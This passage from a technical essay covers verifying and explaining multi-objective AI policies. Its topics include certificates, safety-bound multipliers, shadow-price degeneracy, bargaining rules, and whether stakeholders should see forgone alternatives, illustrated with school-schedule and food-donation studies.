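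In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) treat the weights as part of the certificate. One weight per objective and one value per state together prove statements such as "under every policy, at least one party gets 72/31 or less". To prove that some policy meets a list of minimums, they use a table of how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, much like an occupancy measure. This table is easier to check than the policy itself, because checking the policy requires first working out the probabilities it leads to.

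*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extended this to goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It adapted the frontier-mapping algorithm of Forejt and colleagues, which already computes weights whenever it finds that a target is out of reach. Computing the values for the states takes little extra work, and the new program checks everything in exact arithmetic. Certification at most doubled the running time for many of the 165 test problems, but took much longer for a few. For these goals, the certificates grow exponentially with the number of objectives, whereas a certificate for the discounted rewards used here has only $n+S$ numbers.

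### What to verify when the answer is a lottery

The weights prove that no admissible policy is better than the chosen one. Showing that the chosen policy is safe takes a separate proof, and what that proof must cover depends on how the system randomises.

Suppose that P1 causes harm with probability 3 per cent, each of the other three policies does so with probability 0.5 per cent, and the safety specification allows 1 per cent. The utilitarian choice is then a lottery that picks P1 one time in five and P4 otherwise. Its values to the parties are $(7.2, 3.2, 0.8)$, which total 11.2. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) notes that a mixture of two deterministic policies, like this one, is always enough for problems with a single reward function and one safety bound.

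If the system draws one of the two policies and keeps it, the verifier has to check the harm probability of each policy, the lottery's probabilities and the source of randomness. A faulty random number generator that picked P1 three times in ten would raise the probability of harm to 1.25 per cent. The optimum uses the whole safety allowance, so even a small fault of this kind breaks the bound. Another concern is that copies of the system sharing one draw would all run the 3 per cent policy one time in five.

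A regulator who wants every draw to be safe needs a separate proof for each policy in the lottery, which need contain at most $n+1$ policies. If all of them pass, the lottery is safe regardless of its probabilities or the random number generator. In the example, P1 fails, so the designers have to exclude it.

If the designers instead merge the lottery into one randomising policy, the verifier checks that the policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations and the safety bound, and that the deployed policy is the one this measure describes.

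Merging needs more care for goals with no time limit. Baier and colleagues discuss systems that must stay in some region forever with, say, probability 1/4 and leave it otherwise. A policy that randomises afresh at every step can't do this, because if it keeps having the same chance of leaving, it eventually leaves. Their policy instead makes one random choice on entering the region and remembers the result, so the verifier must include that one bit of memory in the model.

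### Rates of exchange between parties

We can also use the weights to estimate how much utility one party would have to give up for another to gain. The egalitarian point lies inside the triangle P2P3P4, where every point satisfies $u_1+12u_2+18u_3=72$. Close to that point, raising party 3's utility by one unit lowers party 1's by 18 units if party 2's stays the same, or party 2's by 1.5 units if party 1's stays the same. In general, raising party $j$'s utility by one unit lowers party $i$'s by $w_j/w_i$ units if the other parties' utilities stay the same.

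These rates apply only to small changes. Party 1 has 2.32 units to give up, so party 3 can gain at most 0.13 from party 1's losses. In the other direction, party 1 gains 18 units per unit that party 3 gives up, but only until party 3 has lost 0.06. Beyond that, the frontier bends into the triangle P1P3P4, where party 1 gains only 3 units for each unit party 3 gives up.

A party's weight reflects how hard its utility is to produce, though stakeholders could easily mistake it for a measure of favouritism. Party 3's weight is high because the policy that serves it best gives the others nothing. That weight is 18 times party 1's, yet both parties get 72/31. Weights also depend on the units in which the designers record each party's utility.

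### The price of the safety bound

The safety bound also has a multiplier, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as the constraint's "price". In the example with a 1 per cent bound, replacing P4 with P1 entirely would raise the total utility by 1 and the probability of harm by 2.5 percentage points. The multiplier is therefore 0.4 per percentage point, so loosening the bound from 1 to 1.1 per cent would raise the total by 0.04. Keeping a safety margin of 0.1 percentage points against errors would lower the total by the same amount.

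This works for any kind of limit. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a question-answering system that searches a network of facts under limits on search size, time and text length. The multiplier on the text limit is the accuracy the system would gain per extra unit of text.

The multiplier doesn't show who would benefit. When the bound loosens from 1 to 1.1 per cent, party 1 gains 0.24, party 2 loses 0.16 and party 3 loses 0.04, so the total rises by 0.04 even though two of the three parties lose. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a multiplier puts the effect of the solution's movement into one number, so nobody has to calculate the movement. But the parties' individual gains and losses depend on that movement, so a regulator who wants to know them has to compute the new policy.

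Under the egalitarian rule, the multiplier instead measures the rise in the floor, and under the Nash rule it measures the rise in the sum of logarithms.

With the multiplier, a sceptic can also use a plain planner to check a policy that is subject to a safety bound. The planner maximises the total minus 0.4 for each percentage point of harm. P1 and P4 both score 10.8, and the other two policies score less. The bound allows one point of harm, so no admissible policy can have a total above 10.8 + 0.4 = 11.2, which is the total of the chosen lottery.

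A multiplier holds over a range of the bound. In this example the range runs from 0.5 per cent, below which no policy is admissible, to 3 per cent, where the system always follows P1 and a looser bound gains nothing. Larger problems have many such ranges. *Duality* (2025), a Stanford lecture on linear programming, gives a small example in which the multiplier on a limit falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as the limit loosens.

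The multiplier never rises as the bound loosens, because the best attainable total is a concave function of the bound. It therefore gives an upper limit on the gain from loosening the bound by any amount, and a lower limit on the loss from tightening it. For a bound of 5 per cent, it predicts a gain of 1.6, but the true gain is 0.8.

### Two different rates at an edge

At the Nash point of the running example, the weights give the wrong rates of exchange even for tiny changes. Their ratio is 1 : 1.5 : 4, which implies that party 1 loses 4 units of utility for each unit party 3 gains. With party 2's utility held fixed, party 1 actually loses 18. If party 3 instead gives up a unit, party 1 gains only 3.

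The Nash point, a lottery over P3 and P4, lies on the edge where the two triangles meet. Giving party 3 more moves the compromise into the triangle P2P3P4, where party 1 loses 18 units for each unit party 3 gains. Giving party 3 less moves it into the triangle P1P3P4, where the rate is 12/4, or 3. Raising party 3's utility from 1.33 to 1.43 thus lowers party 1's by 1.8, a third of what it has, although the weights predict a loss of 0.4.

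Both triangles touch the Nash point, so any mixture of their weights supports it. The Nash weights are one such mixture, so their rate of 4 has to lie between 3 and 18. Where it falls within that range depends on the parties' gains, not on the shape of the frontier on either side.

The rate of 4 is still a valid limit because no achievable policy has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one. Party 1 must lose at least four units for party 3 to gain one, and can gain at most four units if party 3 loses one. Since the actual loss for a given gain can be larger than the weights imply but never smaller, a party can use the weights to reject a proposal because it requires too large a loss, but not to show that a concession requires only a small one.

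Like the Nash gains, the Nash weights are unique, so a designer who looks only at the gains and weights can't tell whether the point lies on an edge or in the middle of a triangle.

### Degeneracy and the prices that software reports

A linear program can also have several equally valid sets of multipliers if it is degenerate, meaning that more constraints meet at the solution than are needed to determine it. Suppose the designers use a solver to maximise party 1's utility while keeping parties 2 and 3 at their Nash levels, and the valid multipliers for party 3's constraint run from 3 to 18. A simplex solver, which moves from corner to corner, returns either 3 or 18, while an interior-point solver usually returns a value in between.

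Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, shows how misleading this can be. A shadow price is the multiplier read as the value of one more unit. In Ho's example, a planner chooses amounts $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ at the lowest cost that satisfies

$$3A+B+2C \ge 8, \qquad 2A+2B+D \ge 11, \qquad 4A+3C \ge 10.667.$$

At the best solution, $B$ and $C$ are zero, so the first and third requirements both amount to $A \ge 2.667$. Raising either requirement forces $A$ up, but lowering only one does not let $A$ fall, because the other still applies.

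| Requirement | Cost of raising it, per unit | Saving from lowering it, per unit | Price in the LINDO package | Price in Ho's own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |

Someone who relied on LINDO would conclude that raising the first requirement does not worsen the optimal value. In general, the true rate at which the optimal value changes is the smallest value that the requirement's multiplier takes in any valid set of multipliers when the requirement moves in one direction, and the largest when it moves in the other.

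Solvers have a standard feature called ranging, which reports on request how far each requirement's limit can move in each direction before the solver's current description of the solution stops applying. If that distance is positive, the reported shadow price is correct in that direction. LINDO printed zero in both directions for the first and third requirements, so anyone who checked the ranges would have known not to trust either shadow price.

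World models are often degenerate. If the policy never visits a state, all of that state's entries in the occupancy measure are zero, which is more zeros than a typical corner of the polytope has. This alone can reduce the reported ranges to zero. *An Algorithm for the Separation-Preserving Transition of Clusterings* (2020) gives a small linear program that finds how far the weights can actually change before a different solution becomes better. Errors in the world model are harder to handle. Hladík (2023), in *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis*, studies how much the best value can worsen when every number in a problem may be slightly wrong. This is easy to calculate from the solution and its multipliers if the problem isn't degenerate, but Hladík leaves open how to calculate it efficiently and rigorously for degenerate problems.

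### Jumps in the utilitarian choice

Without a safety bound, the utilitarian policy in the running example is P1, worth $(12,0,0)$. Suppose the parties later agree to lower party 1's weight from 1 to $w$. P1 then scores $12w$ and P4 scores $6w+5$. P1 remains the choice until $w$ drops to 5/6, where both score 10. Below 5/6 the choice switches to P4, worth $(6,4,1)$, so an arbitrarily small change in party 1's weight can halve its utility.

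A designer can't predict this from the solution, because the planner returns P1 and its score of 12 but not the runner-up, P4, which scored 11. The best score doesn't jump at $w = 5/6$ either, so a designer who watched only the total would miss the switch. Provided that some policy gives everyone a gain, the Nash gains can't jump like this when the rewards change slightly, because the Nash optimum is unique.

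Ranging can find thresholds for the weights as well as the limits. If only one weight changes and the other two stay at 1, P1 remains the best policy as long as party 1's weight is at least 5/6, party 2's is at most 1.25, or party 3's is at most 2. These ranges don't cover simultaneous changes. If party 1's weight falls to 0.9 and the other two rise to 1.1, each weight is within its own range, but P4 beats P1 by 10.9 to 10.8.

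University of Texas lecture notes on sensitivity analysis make the general point that when $k$ coefficients vary at once, the safe range is a $k$-dimensional polyhedron instead of an interval. For P1 it consists of all the nonnegative weights that satisfy

$$6w_1 \ge 4w_2 + w_3, \qquad 2w_1 \ge w_2, \qquad 3w_1 \ge w_3,$$

one inequality for each rival policy. Three inequalities are easy to read, but a real model has far too many rival policies to list, and the designers have computed only one of them.

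## What stakeholders lose when they cannot see the alternatives

Under the utilitarian rule, parties 2 and 3 in the running example learn that the planner chose P1 and that they get nothing, but not that P4, worth $(6,4,1)$, had a total utility of 11 against P1's 12. The planner would return the same answer if P4 were worth $(1,1,1)$, so they can't tell whether P4 lost narrowly or badly. If they knew how close the result was, they could ask party 1 to accept P4, or ask how accurately the designers had measured party 1's utility.

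If the utilities are exact, the designers have a good defence of P1. Everyone agreed to maximise the total, P1 scores 12 to P4's 11, and the rule would settle nothing if every narrow loser could reopen the decision. But designers usually estimate utilities from surveys or behaviour, and P4 should have won if they overestimated party 1's utilities by more than a fifth. When errors can be that large, a one-point lead is little reason to prefer P1, and the designers need another basis for choosing. Parties 2 and 3 can suggest one only if they know that P4 exists.

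When several options are nearly tied, people can choose among them on other grounds. When San Francisco's school district changed its start times in 2021, researchers looked for schedules with acceptable bus costs instead of the single cheapest one. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of them works, this gave policymakers a few thousand reasonable schedules to explore. Many were affordable, and the one policymakers adopted lets many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time, which makes it easier to organise teacher training.

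A list of scores would not be enough to show stakeholders how the alternatives differ. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns that policies with similar scores can behave very differently, so people who choose by position on the frontier may overlook something important. In principle, a party that cares about the difference should have included it in its reward function, but it may not think of it until it sees what the policies do.

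### How much depends on the rule

The four rules give the parties in the running example very different utilities.

| Rule | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 5.33 | 3.56 | 1.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.05 | 2.53 | 1.68 |
| Egalitarian | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Party 1 does best under the utilitarian rule, party 2 under the Nash rule and party 3 under the egalitarian rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is neither the best nor the worst for any party. Whoever chooses the rule largely decides who does well, and parties who see only the final policy cannot know this.

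In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue that letting engineers combine several goals into one reward function puts "decision power where it does not belong". The engineers have to assume what the real decision-makers want and guess how the reward will change the system's behaviour. Doubling the reward for electricity, for example, need not double the electricity produced.

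One defence of hiding the table is that parties should choose a rule before they know what it will give them. A party that doesn't know whether it will be in party 1's position or party 3's has to judge the rules on their merits. Once it has seen the table, it has a reason to argue for whichever rule favours it. The defence is weaker if the parties can guess their positions. For instance, a party whose wishes are easy to satisfy can expect to do well under the utilitarian rule.

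People don't always argue for their own advantage, though. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations such as food pantries. They built a statistical model of each participant's priorities, then used the models to vote on where each donation should go. Asked how to divide the votes, participants on average gave 46 per cent to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Fourteen of the 15 who answered, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last. But donors have little at stake once the food has left their premises, so this is weak evidence about parties who could lose a lot.

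Even if all the parties could see the frontier, they would still need a rule, a vote or an arbitrator to choose a policy from it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, want designers to report moral trade-offs explicitly, but they acknowledge that moral objectives usually have no common scale and that the frontier does not fully determine which policy to choose.

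### The decision-support case for many policies

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning argue more broadly for computing many policies, because people often can't say what they want until they see what is possible. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the planner produces one policy for the system to follow if the weights on the objectives are known in advance. Otherwise, it produces a set of policies and a person selects one, which is called decision support. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) points out that the person's utility function may then never become explicit, because the person just picks a policy.

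Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water in winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake low enough to avoid floods. Other stakeholders care about hydropower or boating. Describing everyone's preferences accurately in advance would be difficult or impossible, so Hayes and colleagues would compute the efficient policies first and let a local council or government choose among them.

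Seeing the results can also reveal that an objective is missing. In another of their examples, a system controls a city's traffic and treats pollution as a single total. A map of the resulting pollution shows high levels around a school. The designers then split the objective into overall pollution and pollution near sensitive places, and plan again. Nobody had thought about the school before, though they had stated their preferences honestly and those preferences hadn't changed.

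A designer who stops at the first acceptable policy may also miss better ones. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of an oil-cooled clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first combined speed and smoothness into one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several weightings of the two and found better policies.

This literature mostly concerns one decision-maker who has several objectives and doesn't know how to weigh them. The bargaining rules instead assume that each party's utility function is already known. If that is true, Hayes and colleagues advise computing a single policy. Their default is to first collect whatever is known about people's preferences, then compute only the policies that could still turn out to be best, because the full frontier is typically too large and can take a prohibitive amount of computation. So the disagreement is mainly about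 whether stakeholders know their own utility functions well enough before they see any options.

San Francisco's school district wanted to divide the city into zones and let families apply to any school in their zone. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo found in *Optimization Meets Participation* that no map could meet all of the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance between zones. Somebody had to decide which constraints to relax and by how much. Without computational tools, stakeholders often couldn't say how strict a constraint should be, because that depended on what else they would have to give up.

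The trade-offs were hard to guess. In simulations, only the maps with six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the percentage of historically underserved students in them. A map with 18 small zones put substantially more students in a school within half a mile of home. A parent who wants both diverse schools and short journeys needs these results to decide sensibly how much of one to trade for the other.

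Letting parties revise their preferences after seeing the options also makes it easier for them to lie. Party 3 can gain by reporting that P4 is worth nothing to it, but it can only work this out if it knows what the policies are worth to the others. Lee and colleagues considered the same risk in their food-donation system and judged it small because no individual controls the result, though that reason is weaker with three parties than with 23 voters.

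Making the process obscure to prevent manipulation may also confuse honest participants. A San Francisco school district survey asked people to weigh equity, excellence and access. Luis Villa, a lawyer and parent interviewed by Mission Local, had some sympathy with the aim of stopping parents from gaming the survey to save their own child's school, but found the survey "completely opaque".

### Renegotiation and accountability

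Suppose the parties adopt the Nash policy, and a court later rules that parties 2 and 3 must each get at least 2. The Nash policy gives party 3 only 1.33, so the parties have to renegotiate. If they know only the Nash utilities, they can't tell how much party 1 can still get. Knowing the supporting weights would help, but the parties can use them to predict the effects of only small changes well, and sometimes not even those. The frontier shows that every achievable point satisfies $4u_1+3u_2+12u_3\le 48$, so party 1 can get at most 4.5 under the ruling, and a lottery worth $(4.5,2,2)$ achieves this.

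Forejt and colleagues mention that once the frontier has been computed, people can use it to answer further questions about the same objectives quickly, without any more model checking. This saves computation only if people ask enough questions. By their timings, computing the frontier takes less time than running each query separately by the second query in the largest scheduling problem, but only after about 15 queries in the largest team-formation model with three objectives.

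Access matters as well as computing time. A party without the world model and a planner has to ask the system's operator to run each new query, and the operator may be the organisation the party wants to hold to account. If the designers have published the frontier, the party can look up the answer without asking the operator. But a published frontier goes out of date when the designers correct the world model, and it doesn't cover objectives that nobody included, such as pollution near the school.

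Some designs would produce a list of alternatives. Turan, Collins and colleagues describe one in an outline for an earlier plan of Dalrymple's. For decisions that can't be blended by degrees, the first stage lists all the efficient decisions, or a representative sample of them, and the second finds the lottery over that list with the largest product of gains. The designers could publish the list without further computation, whereas a method that maximises the product directly doesn't produce one.

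Accountability also requires explanations. A contrastive explanation gives the reason a system did one thing instead of another. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot was trained on a single combined reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by 3.451. If it kept its objectives separate, it can report that swerving would have reduced the chance of breaking the vase to almost zero but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then dispute the estimate, or accept it and say that the small risk was worth taking.

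This is a reason to keep the parties' utilities separate, but not to map the frontier. Designers can maximise a sum and still record what each party gets under the chosen policy and under any alternative that someone asks about. A good explanation needs more than scores, however. *TREX* (2026) reports that there are few methods for explaining multi-objective policies. They mostly summarise scores or highlight important states, and show little about the behaviour that produces a trade-off.

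### Too much to read, and too much to fight over

Nobody can picture a frontier in 50 dimensions. Forejt and colleagues concentrate on two objectives partly because these are the most practical to draw. Charting every pair of 50 parties would take 1,225 charts, each leaving out the other 48 parties. The frontier may have far more vertices than that. With 50 parties, the earlier example of pairs who disagree about yes-or-no decisions has about 34 million vertices, which would take more than a year to read at one per second without a break.

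But that frontier can be described much more briefly, as 25 yes-or-no questions that each concern two parties. So a large frontier may be easy to explain if the decisions behind it are separate. Even when they aren't, each person may care about only a small part of the result. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses a version of the San Francisco start-time problem with ten schools and three possible start times, for a total of 59,049 schedules. A typical parent in this example wants their own child's school to start no earlier than 8:30 and wants few changes for everyone else. The parent needs software that can find the schedules that fit, and doesn't need to read all 59,049.

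Seeing the alternatives may also harden people's positions. A party that knows about P2 may start to feel entitled to its ideal of 6 and see the Nash policy's 3.56 as a loss. Each party can also use the table to find the rule that serves it best. If bargaining then breaks down, everyone in the running example gets 0.

*WeBuildAI*, a study of food donation, offers a little evidence on whether seeing other groups' priorities hardens people's positions. Participants saw charts of those priorities. Eight felt reassured that the groups shared their basic principles, and three were pleased to see differences. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave less weight to poverty, income and access to food, but still considered the algorithm fair. Positions could harden more in other settings, because these participants saw priorities rather than the policies they might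 have had, and nobody was bargaining over a large personal loss.

Stakeholders may still object to a plan when the alternatives are hidden from them. Boston's school committee voted unanimously for new school start times that researchers had helped to optimise. UVA Darden reports that parents, community groups and city councillors objected, and that the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote. *Let's Have a Conversation* attributes the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded from the process.

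### Whether forgone options are irrelevant

John Nash derived the product rule from a few axioms. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the rule to choose the same outcome when other options are removed, as long as the disagreement point hasn't changed. This suggests an argument against disclosure. If removing the options that the parties gave up wouldn't change the decision, the parties don't need to know about them.

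The running example shows what the axiom requires. Neither the Nash lottery nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery uses P2, so the system would never follow it under either rule. Removing P2 leaves the Nash outcome at $(5.33, 3.56, 1.33)$. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, however, removing P2 lowers party 2's ideal from 6 to 4 and moves the outcome from $(5.05, 2.53, 1.68)$ to $(5.33, 1.78, 1.78)$, so party 2 loses 30 per cent of its utility.

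The argument against disclosure fails for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because each party's share depends partly on its best option. Nobody can check the shares without knowing the ideal point, which records those best options. The designers have already computed it and should at least publish it.

Under the Nash rule, if party 2 objects that the system could have followed P2, the designers can cite the axiom and reply that the parties would have reached the same agreement without P2. Party 2 might also suspect that the designers missed a policy with a larger product of gains. The axiom doesn't address that suspicion, because whether a policy has the largest product depends on all the others. But party 2 can use the supporting weights to check the designers' choice without seeing a list of policies.

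Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to support it. The utilitarian rule with fixed units also satisfies the axiom, because it selects P1 whether or not P4 is available. But parties 2 and 3 have a stronger objection to P1 when P4 is available, because P4 would have given them 4 and 1 respectively while reducing the total by only one unit. The axiom requires the same choice in both cases, but that doesn't mean the losing parties have equally good reason to accept it in both.

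The axiom is also disputed. Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reject it, so citing it to them assumes what they deny. The axiom is a stronger justification if everyone accepted the Nash rule beforehand and understood how it might affect them. The designers could show the parties how the four rules divide the gains in invented problems. The parties could then see how much depends on the rule without learning which one favours them.

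ARIA's call for proposals lists representation, accountability and explanation as possible sources of legitimacy. The axiom provides none of these, because it concerns only how a rule's choice changes when the options change.

### Studies of people who saw trade-offs

The food-donation study is one of the more detailed accounts of stakeholders using trade-off information about a real service. It lasted a year, and 15 of its 23 participants completed all the individual sessions. They compared pairs of possible recipients, set scores for factors such as distance and poverty, and chose which of the two resulting models represented them better. For each donation, the final system showed the twelve recipients with the most points and the average rank each group gave them, and a human dispatcher made the decision.

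Seven participants asked for each group's first choice to be added, because the top twelve often included none of them. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short journeys, but they learned from the information they were shown that the volunteers' models varied. One staff member began to question the weight she gave to travel time.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which here runs from 0 (every recipient gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one recipient gets them all), was 42 under the algorithm and 68 under the human dispatchers. The median trip was 5.5 miles under the algorithm and 6.15 under the dispatchers. These results show that the participants built a good algorithm, but not that seeing the trade-offs helped, because no comparison group received only a recommendation. The participants were also volunteers, who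 may have been unusually willing to cooperate.

School start times provide evidence on a larger scale. Arthur Delarue, who worked on Boston's plan, redesigned San Francisco's schedule with Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin. In Boston, computing one optimised schedule took 30 minutes. A simpler estimate of bus costs cut the computing time to tens of seconds, so San Francisco's policymakers could select constraints in a spreadsheet and see what was possible. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that the district changed the times of all 133 schools and now saves more than $5 million a year on transport.

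The team also surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022. UVA Darden reports that a majority of the elementary school parents and staff approved of the changes. In the 5,773 ratings analysed for a Georgia Tech student poster (2023), average satisfaction was 3.26, slightly on the satisfied side. Satisfaction with the compromise varied by group, from an average of 2.90 among American Indian and Alaskan Native families to 3.68 among Pacific Islander families.

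The contrast with Boston supports showing people the alternatives, but the two cities differed in other ways. California law required San Francisco to move to later start times, and the pandemic had already closed its classrooms, which made change easier. The survey also measured approval of the schedule, not the effect of using the spreadsheet.

Controlled studies tend to be smaller and to involve people choosing for themselves. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists earlier experiments on decisions with several criteria, including one with 65 students evaluating mobile phone packages, one with 29 choosing between apartments, and one on energy policy with nine engineers and 14 teachers. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 online workers chose magazine cover photos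 that balanced realism against vivid colour, and rated the effort and trust involved in different ways of giving feedback. Such studies can show whether an interface is easy to use, but not whether 50 parties with opposed interests would agree more easily if they saw the frontier.

Researchers also need to distinguish informed changes of mind from suggestibility, since people may accept an alternative simply because someone shows it to them. The user study in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) controls for this. Participants read a short profile of a traveller and compare a plan that meets the traveller's original requirements with one that doesn't. In half of the six scenarios, the second plan compensates for what it lacks with something the traveller values, according to the profile. In the other half, it offers something the traveller gives no weight to, so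 participants who choose it are probably doing so because it was offered.

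## Recovering some of the lost information with extra computations

Parties 2 and 3 did not learn about P4 because the designers ran one rule once and published only the result. The designers can tell people much more without mapping the whole frontier. The options below differ in what they show and in how many programs they require. A program is one optimisation over occupancy measures, like the ones for the egalitarian and Nash policies. For a small world model, a program takes well under a second. If only a planner can handle the model, a program that maximises a fixed weighted sum takes one single-objective solve, and other programs take from a few solves to many thousands.

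### Running all four rules

The designers can run all four rules on the reward functions they already have and publish the four results. This requires solving $n+4$ programs, $n$ of them to find the ideal point. In the running example, party 1 learns that the choice of rule is worth almost ten units to it.

The designers can then score each policy by the other rules' measures, which takes only arithmetic. The table gives each score as a percentage of the best any policy achieves.

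| Policy | Total | Smallest gain | Geometric mean of gains | Smallest share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash | 85% | 57% | 100% | 79% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 77% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Egalitarian | 58% | 100% | 79% | 46% |

Parties who can't agree on a rule might settle for the Kalai–Smorodinsky policy, which scores above 70 per cent on every measure. However, the scores in the first two columns depend on the units of utility.

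Four results can still miss a good option. P4 has a total of 11, gives every party something and needs no lottery, yet none of the rules selects it on its own. If a regulator forbids lotteries, P1 is the only usable policy on the list.

With only a planner, the Nash rule takes most of the computation. At the accuracy used earlier (0.1, or 10 per cent for the Nash rule), the bounds for all four rules add up to about 950 solves for three parties, 12,500 for 30 and 177,000 for 300. Without the Nash rule, the totals are 114, 373 and 873.

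### Each party's best case

Designers who run only one rule can still compute the ideal point with $n$ solves and tell each party what share of its ideal it gets. They can also publish what everyone else would get under each party's favourite policy, since evaluating a policy requires no further planning.

The ideal point doesn't show how well the parties could do together. If P4 were worth $(11,5,3)$ instead of $(6,4,1)$, the ideal point would still be $(12,6,4)$, but P4 would then give every party at least three quarters of its ideal.

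A list of favourite policies can also lead to a bad compromise. Parties who see only P1, P2 and P3 might propose taking turns, which gives them $(4,2,1.33)$. The Nash policy gives party 3 the same amount and the other two considerably more.

### Answering questions on demand

A party may have a narrower question, such as how much the others would lose if it got a little more. The designers can answer it with a single query of the kind that Forejt and colleagues timed, which maximises one objective subject to minimums for the others. In one of their examples, a query shows that a system required to reach one target with probability at least 0.7 can reach another with probability at most 0.3.

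The supporting weights do not show the uneven rates of exchange at the Nash point of the running example, $(5.33, 3.56, 1.33)$, but two such queries are enough to find them. Maximising $u_1$ subject to $u_2 \ge 3.56$ and $u_3 \ge 1.43$ gives 3.53, so party 1 loses 18 units of utility for each unit party 3 gains. Maximising $u_3$ subject to $u_1 \ge 5.63$ and $u_2 \ge 3.56$ gives 1.23, so party 1 gains only 3 units for each unit party 3 gives up.

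Considering one pair of parties at a time can make a large change look impossible when it only requires two parties to share the loss. If party 3 asks for a whole extra unit while party 2 keeps what it has, no policy can provide it, because party 3 could gain only 0.30 even if party 1 gave up everything. But if the designers run the Nash rule again with a minimum of 2.33 for party 3, the result is $(3.33, 2.22, 2.33)$. Party 3 gets its extra unit, party 1 loses 2 and party 2 loses 1.33.

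Querying every ordered pair of parties takes $n(n-1)$ programs, or 9,900 for 100 parties. A three-objective query on Forejt and colleagues' largest team-formation model took 9.5 seconds. At that speed, 9,900 programs would take 26 hours on one computer. Queries with minimums for 99 parties would take longer, but they can run in parallel. Calculating how much the others would lose if each party in turn got an extra unit, with the loss shared by the agreed rule, takes only $n$ programs and is probably more useful.

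Queries reveal only what somebody thinks to ask about. Parties 2 and 3 could have found P4 by asking for the largest total that gives each of them at least 1, but nothing in the published result would have prompted them to ask.

### A small portfolio of policies

Designers can also prepare a few policies in advance, so that for each rule in a family, at least one of the policies is nearly the best. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) call this set a portfolio in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. Their rules are the means $W_\alpha$ from the first section, with the exponent written as $p = 1-\alpha$, so that $p=-\infty$ gives the minimum and $p=1$ the average. For every $p$, the portfolio must contain a policy that scores at least a chosen fraction $c$, say 0.9, of the best possible score.

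The algorithm moves through the family from the minimum to the average.

1. Start at $p_0 = -\ln n/\ln(1/c)$ and compute the best policy there. With three parties and $c=0.9$, $p_0$ is about $-10$.
2. Search, by repeated halving, for a larger value of $p$ up to which this policy is still good enough.
3. Compute the best policy at the new value, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until $p$ reaches 1.

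The search can start at $p_0$ because the mean there is never more than $1/c$ times the smallest gain, so a policy that maximizes either one is good enough for the other. These means never fall as $p$ rises, so if a policy's score at $p=a$ is at least $c$ times the best score at $p=b$, the policy is good enough everywhere between $a$ and $b$, and the algorithm doesn't have to check the values in between.

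Kim and colleagues proved that the size of the portfolio is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/c)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest reward divided by the smallest. The number of parties doesn't appear in this bound. It affects only the number of programs, which grows with $\ln\ln n$, so slowly that going from 30 parties to 300 raises the bound by about 40 per cent. All rewards have to be positive, though. The running example contains zeros, which make $\kappa$ infinite, and the bound then gives no limit.

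A small portfolio still exists there. A lottery with probability 7/27 on P3 and 20/27 on P4 is worth $(4.44, 2.96, 1.78)$ and scores at least 76 per cent of the best for every $p$. If the portfolio instead contains P4 and a lottery with 40 per cent on P3 and 60 per cent on P4, worth $(3.6, 2.4, 2.2)$, at least one of them scores 91 per cent of the best or more for every $p$. Parties who disagree about how much extra weight the worst-off should get could compare those two policies instead of arguing about $p$.

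Kim and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation because it runs only one program per policy. It starts with $p_0$ and 1, then keeps adding the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered. The table compares the two methods in three settings. In the health setting, an Indian charity's programme for mothers can make only a limited number of live calls each week to keep people listening to its recorded messages. "Worst score" is the portfolio's lowest score for any $p$ that Kim and colleagues checked, as a fraction of the best.

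| Setting | Policies | Programs, full method | Worst score, full method | Worst score, one program per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid, 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 2 | 9 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| | 5 | 62 | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| Health calls | 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| | 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
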